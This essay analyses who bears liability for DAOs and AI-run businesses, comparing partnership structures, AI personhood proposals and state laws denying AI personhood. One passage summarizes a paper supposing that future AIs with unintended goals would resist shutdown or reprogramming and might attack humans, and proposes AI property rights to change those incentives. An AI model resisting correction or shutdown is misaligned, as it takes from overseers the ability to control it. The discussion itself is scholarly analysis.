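Reyes and Hurt think partnership law holds the wrong people liable. They imagine an art student who paints one section of a community mural and years later has to pay because another section infringed somebody's copyright. A programmer who contributes a few lines of free code to a DAO's software could be in much the same position. Such heavy liability rests on the assumption that partners choose and trust one another, but tokenholders often do not know one another and come and go constantly.

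Reyes recommended the business trust in 2019. She and Hurt later reconsidered the options because securities enforcement had increased and Congress had passed the Corporate Transparency Act. They offer as one alternative the limited liability partnership (LLP), a general partnership that files a short form to protect its partners from the firm's debts. Delaware's form gives the number of partners but not their names. Partners remain liable for their own wrongs and those of people they supervise.

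An LLP has much the same weakness as an LLC for an injured stranger. Some states try to reduce it by requiring insurance or reserves. Oklahoma, for example, requires LLPs outside the professions to carry at least $500,000 of insurance, while Delaware requires insurance only from LLPs that provide legal services. Reyes and Hurt conclude that Delaware will probably be the best choice for a DAO because it has broad eligibility rules, offers privacy and lets partners waive duties to each other. But a DAO that took their advice would also avoid Oklahoma's insurance requirement, which protects victims.

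Reyes and Hurt's more original proposal is a joint venture based on a contract rather than an entity statute. Courts usually apply partnership law to joint ventures and disregard clauses in which people who run a business together deny being partners. But in 2021, in *Symbiont.io v. Ipreo Holdings*, the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that two companies had formed a joint venture without forming a partnership. The companies had a detailed agreement that removed their fiduciary duties to each other, and the court decided their dispute under that agreement. Reyes and Hurt propose that DAO members could sign a similar contract when they buy their tokens.

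A joint venture contract could protect DAO members from one another's claims. If a hack emptied the DAO's accounts and every victim had signed a waiver, none could recover the loss from other members. Anyone who had not signed could still sue, and Reyes and Hurt accept that "no amount of contracting among the venturers can create limited liability" toward outsiders. Their introduction and conclusion present the joint venture as a way to avoid personal liability, which is true only of claims between members.

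In the charger example, the burned customers would do better suing such a venture than suing a Wyoming DAO. Once the venture's $200,000 ran out, they could seek the other $800,000 from the members personally. If the members could pay, each customer would receive the full $100,000.

Reyes and Hurt suggest that members could prevent this by each holding tokens through a separate company, so that a judgment would reach only what those companies owned. If the companies held $100,000 in total, the ten customers would share $300,000, or $30,000 each. Members would have to pay to set up the companies, and the customers would be nearly as badly off as if the venture had been an LLC.

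Even the protection between members is uncertain. *Symbiont* involved sophisticated companies that had negotiated with each other, and neither was an injured outsider. Reyes and Hurt also acknowledge that the contract may not bind someone who later buys a token from another holder. Samuels bought his tokens on an exchange, so the waiver might not have bound him. If the tokens were securities, the waiver could not have blocked his claim anyway, because federal law voids agreements to waive the Securities Act's protections.

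Since many DAOs will never draft a contract, Reyes and Hurt also want to amend the uniform partnership act that most states follow. Under their draft, courts would not treat a dispersed community as a partnership merely because it coordinates through digital tokens, as long as members can make money only by selling, investing or redeploying their own tokens. This exception would probably cover Tornado Cash, whose tokens carried votes but no share of revenue. Lido would have trouble qualifying because it collects fees and could distribute them to tokenholders.

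In a 2023 article that Reyes and Hurt discuss, Bayern argued that whether people are partners should depend on whether they intend to run a business for profit without registering it, not on the technology they use to associate. Reyes and Hurt agree that context is important but think a small change to the statute would give courts better guidance.

This amendment would go further than the joint venture because it could remove outsiders' claims as well as members'. Someone harmed by a protected community's software would have no company to sue and no partners liable for the group's debts, and would have to find an individual developer or user who was personally at fault. This result is fair to a programmer who contributed a few lines of code, but Reyes and Hurt do not propose insurance or a compensation fund for victims who cannot find anyone responsible.

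## Proposals for AI personhood and laws against it, 2024 to 2026

Reyes asked how much personhood to give a business run by software. Between 2024 and 2026, other writers asked whether the software itself should be a legal person, able to own money and be held liable for harm in its own name. Over roughly the same period, several American states passed laws to rule this out.

### Giving an AI something to lose

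The most detailed case for AI rights is about preventing catastrophe rather than compensating victims. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) considers future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have goals their makers did not intend. Under current law, such a system would be its maker's property. The maker would want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system would have reason to resist.

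Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Each side gets 1,000 points if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

They would change the game by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and each side would gain 3 points. After 1,667 such bargains, each side would have 5,001 points, more than it could gain by attacking. A single agreement not to fight would not work, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. A bare right not to be switched off would not work either, because it would help AIs only at humans' expense, so humans could not credibly promise to keep honoring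 it.

Salib and Goldstein's numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how patient the players are. They leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and write that including it would generally just require more bargains. With their figures, though, a player who values each gain 0.1% less than the one before could never collect more than 3,000 points' worth, so no number of bargains would beat a successful attack. Each side also still does best to attack if it expects the other to attack.

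Salib and Goldstein's argument about liability doesn't depend on these figures. An AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose by breaking the law, but one with money can pay damages, and the state can bar it from certain transactions, much as a lawyer can be disbarred. LoPucki had worried that a program risks only the resources it spends. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have enough to lose that the risk deters them from breaking the law.

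In return, AIs would have duties. The law might forbid them to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. It might also require them to log how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, because a violation might cause no immediate harm.

A penalty of that kind may deter an AI without compensating anyone it has injured. Suppose an AI sold phone chargers that burned ten customers, and it owed them $1 million but had only $200,000. Because the AI could own property, the customers could collect $20,000 each, but they would get the rest only if it kept trading and paid them from later earnings. Once its money was gone, a further fine would also do little to deter it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

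Salib and Goldstein's proposal differs less from Reyes's than it seems to. They would give rights to the most autonomous systems, while she would give the most autonomous businesses the fewest rights. But her Limited Personhood only works if the business can own property and make contracts, which are two of the three rights Salib and Goldstein propose.

### Arresting an AI like a ship

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) start from a problem closer to Reyes's. They describe an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A society could then let people sue an AI without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

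They model their proposal on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. It could likewise seize an AI's working capital or "arrest" its software. So that there is something to seize, they suggest a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slaveholder could give an enslaved person to trade with. The law could require an AI to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

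Reyes sets no such condition, so this could protect victims better. But the Roman fund also capped the slaveholder's liability. If the charger seller's fund held $200,000 and the same cap applied, each customer would get $20,000, even if the AI's owner were rich.

Leibo and colleagues would also require some AIs to register, and a court could take away an AI's registered title to do business. They suggest making digital identities non-transferable so that a bad record stays attached to the AI. Taking away the title would stop a dangerous AI, but it might not raise any money, because a title that nobody else can use has no resale value.

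A simpler rule would require every AI to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this is not enough, because sponsors can die, hide, or argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the AI did. A legislature could deal with that last argument by making sponsors liable regardless of fault. Sponsors who die or hide are a harder problem, and Leibo and colleagues' proposal is most useful in those cases.

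The comparison with ships may not support personhood, however. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard point out that a lawsuit against a ship or casks of wine lets a court take possession of a thing whose owner is absent or unknown, but does not make the thing a legal person. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless AI's funds without making the AI a person, and the burned customers could still collect from the same $200,000.

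More broadly, they distinguish "fictional" legal persons such as corporations, which the law creates and can abolish, from "non-fictional" persons, human beings, whom the law only recognizes. The United Nations calls this recognition legal identity, and it brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. They argue that treating every future AI as an object could make the law incoherent, for example when people want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

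Limited Personhood clearly treats personhood as a legal fiction, because Reyes says that an Autonomous Entity is a person only as long as a state allows it. Her fallback of returning the AI to its developers as property depends on this, since a court could not do so if the AI had a legal identity that included freedom from slavery. A state that wanted to use both approaches would have to decide in advance which systems belonged under each.

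### Duties and jobs without personhood

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI legal duties without legal personhood in *Law-Following AI* (2025). As Salib and Goldstein describe the proposal, developers would train AIs to be internally motivated to obey the law. This could prevent injuries, but it would not create a new defendant or a fund to compensate victims, so an injured customer would still have to sue a developer, seller or user under ordinary law.

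Another possibility is to let an AI manage a company that remains responsible for its own debts. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, cites Robert Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) in discussing whether personhood could let AIs serve as corporate directors, a job they might do better than humans. The company's customers would still sue the company. The director's personhood would help them only if they had a claim against the director personally and the director had money or insurance.

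The proposals differ most in what would happen once the charger seller's $200,000 is gone. The table shows the outcome under each proposal. Only Reyes's row concerns a business rather than the AI itself.

| Proposal | Whom the customers sue | Where more money could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes | The business | Insurance, if it has any, or developers whom another rule makes liable |
| Salib and Goldstein | The AI | Its later earnings |
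| Leibo and colleagues | The AI, or its owner if there is one | Required insurance or capital |
| *Law-Following AI* | The developer, seller or user | That defendant's own money or insurance |

### A company built to fail

*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) presents the case against AI personhood from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI. Brakel argues that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks that the firm would not take itself, and allow it to fail when things went wrong. The entity's separate legal status would shield the people behind it from liability.

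Firms can already try this with an ordinary subsidiary, as Brakel acknowledges in making the comparison. But a subsidiary usually has human managers, who may refuse to do something dangerous and can be personally liable if they take part in a wrong. It also has a parent company that a court can sometimes hold liable by piercing the corporate veil. An AI entity with no owner or human manager would provide neither protection.

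Reyes's property fallback would not stop a firm that completed the formalities from shielding its assets. If a company with $50 million sells the faulty chargers itself, the customers can collect their full $1 million. If it first moves the product into an Autonomous Entity with $200,000 and no insurance, they may collect only $200,000. Her proposal answers Brakel's objection only if the state also requires enough insurance or capital.

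Reserving a separate status for the most autonomous systems also creates a bad incentive. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models* argues that if only a sufficiently autonomous AI can shield its developers, they have a reason to avoid releasing anything less autonomous. The same incentive could arise under Reyes's scheme, because a company would gain protection by removing the people who might have noticed that the chargers were dangerous.

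Brakel worries about copying partly for political reasons. Someone could make millions of near-identical copies of an AI overnight, which would make "one person, one vote" meaningless, and AIs with free-speech rights could flood public debate. Reyes's limits on rights address these concerns well.

Limited Personhood doesn't stop anyone from using copies to divide up money. If ten copies of the charger business each had a separate company with $20,000, and one company sold the whole faulty batch, its ten customers would get $2,000 each. A court might treat the ten companies as one business, but Limited Personhood doesn't require it to. Leibo and colleagues propose recording which person or AI created each new AI, and perhaps putting new AIs from a sanctioned operator on probation. These records would at least help the customers find the other nine companies.

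Brakel also doubts that taking an AI's money or threatening to switch it off works as punishment. This is a serious objection to using AI liability for deterrence, but a weaker one to using it for compensation, since a customer who collects $20,000 has the money whether or not the loss changes the AI's behavior.

In her 2026 statement *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson objects to AI personhood even when it comes with few rights. She thinks nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. She writes that if the law gave responsibility to something people can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital".

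Responsibility is the part of personhood that Reyes most wants to give an Autonomous Entity, so cutting its other rights does not address Bryson's objection, even though Reyes could agree that the entity is no one's peer. The property fallback addresses the objection only partly, because it points to the developers. They may be unpaid open-source programmers, and the investors who profited from the business may be different people.

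### What the state laws forbid

Three states have laws that expressly deny personhood to AI or exclude it from the legal definition of a person:

- Idaho's 2022 law provides that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", along with nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects.
- Utah's 2024 law tells government bodies that they "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and a long list of other things.
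- Tennessee's 2026 law, as FastDemocracy summarizes it, excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state code.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also counts North Dakota. But Liebman explains that the state's legislators removed the ban before passing the bill in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". The bill's first version would have denied personhood even to corporations.

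The three laws would block proposals to make an AI itself a defendant, but none appears to cover an LLC run by software, such as Bayern's memberless LLC. The LLC is the legal person, and the software is not. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* makes a similar point, that these laws do not address whether non-persons can run corporations.

It is unclear which companies Idaho's ban on AI personhood exempts. The sponsor replaced the first draft with one that protects business entities that state law recognized before July 1, 2022. Read literally, this might protect only companies that existed before that date. A court would more likely read it as protecting the kinds of company that the law recognized by then, because otherwise every newer corporation would have to show that it was not an "inanimate object". Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal the ban because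 it conflicts with the personhood of corporations operated through AI. Liebman cites both Halsey and Reyes on this overlap between AI and corporate personhood.

Tennessee's sponsors were also thinking about companies. House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. The new definition of "person" might keep software out of any office that a statute reserves for a person, but it would not obviously stop a human officer from doing whatever a program recommended.

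These laws could matter more to a software business that never registered, because an Idaho or Utah court might have to refuse to treat the software itself as a defendant. The same problem could arise if another country made AIs legal persons. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, though a court might treat these as ordinary foreign companies.

Ohio's House Bill 469, still pending in June 2026, would go further. It would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). This would probably prevent an LLC from naming software as its manager, but it is less clear whether the bill would stop Bayern's arrangement, in which the LLC's operating agreement requires the company to follow a program that holds no office.

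The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The state's House passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it apparently did not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) lists a law on AI in schools among the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules.

The sponsor's concern is reasonable, and a ban would help against a company that blames its chatbot. It would do much less against a company that puts the chatbot in charge of an LLC with $200 in its account. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* argues that a blanket ban on AI liability does not strengthen corporate accountability. To strengthen it, a legislature would have to specify which human or company pays and ensure that they have enough money to do so.

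### Who pays for a Dot's purchases

Most current AI products are far from what these proposals describe. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Reyes's 2021 categories predate Dots, so the analysis below is an inference from her scheme.

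Suppose Ana, who owns the vending-machine business with Ben, asks a Dot to order 50 locks at $12 each. It orders 500, and the bill is $6,000 instead of $600. The seller would seek payment from Ana, or from the LLC if the Dot used the company's account. Contract and agency law would determine whether the order binds them. Ana might have a claim against OpenAI if the product was defective, subject to its terms of service. Suing the Dot would be pointless because it has no money of its own in this example.

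Reyes would probably class Ana's company as a Traditional Plus business, like Amazon with its warehouse robots, and give the Dot no personhood. Someone who uses a Dot to buy groceries is not running a business, so Reyes's categories do not strictly apply, but the Dot is still a tool. Making the Dot a person could hurt the lock seller, because Ana could argue that the Dot owed the debt, and its account is empty.

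The answer could change if Ana gave a similar agent control of an LLC with its own bank account and then left the company. If no human was involved in running it, the business would be closer to Reyes's Autonomous Entity, even if the agent used the same model and bought the same locks.
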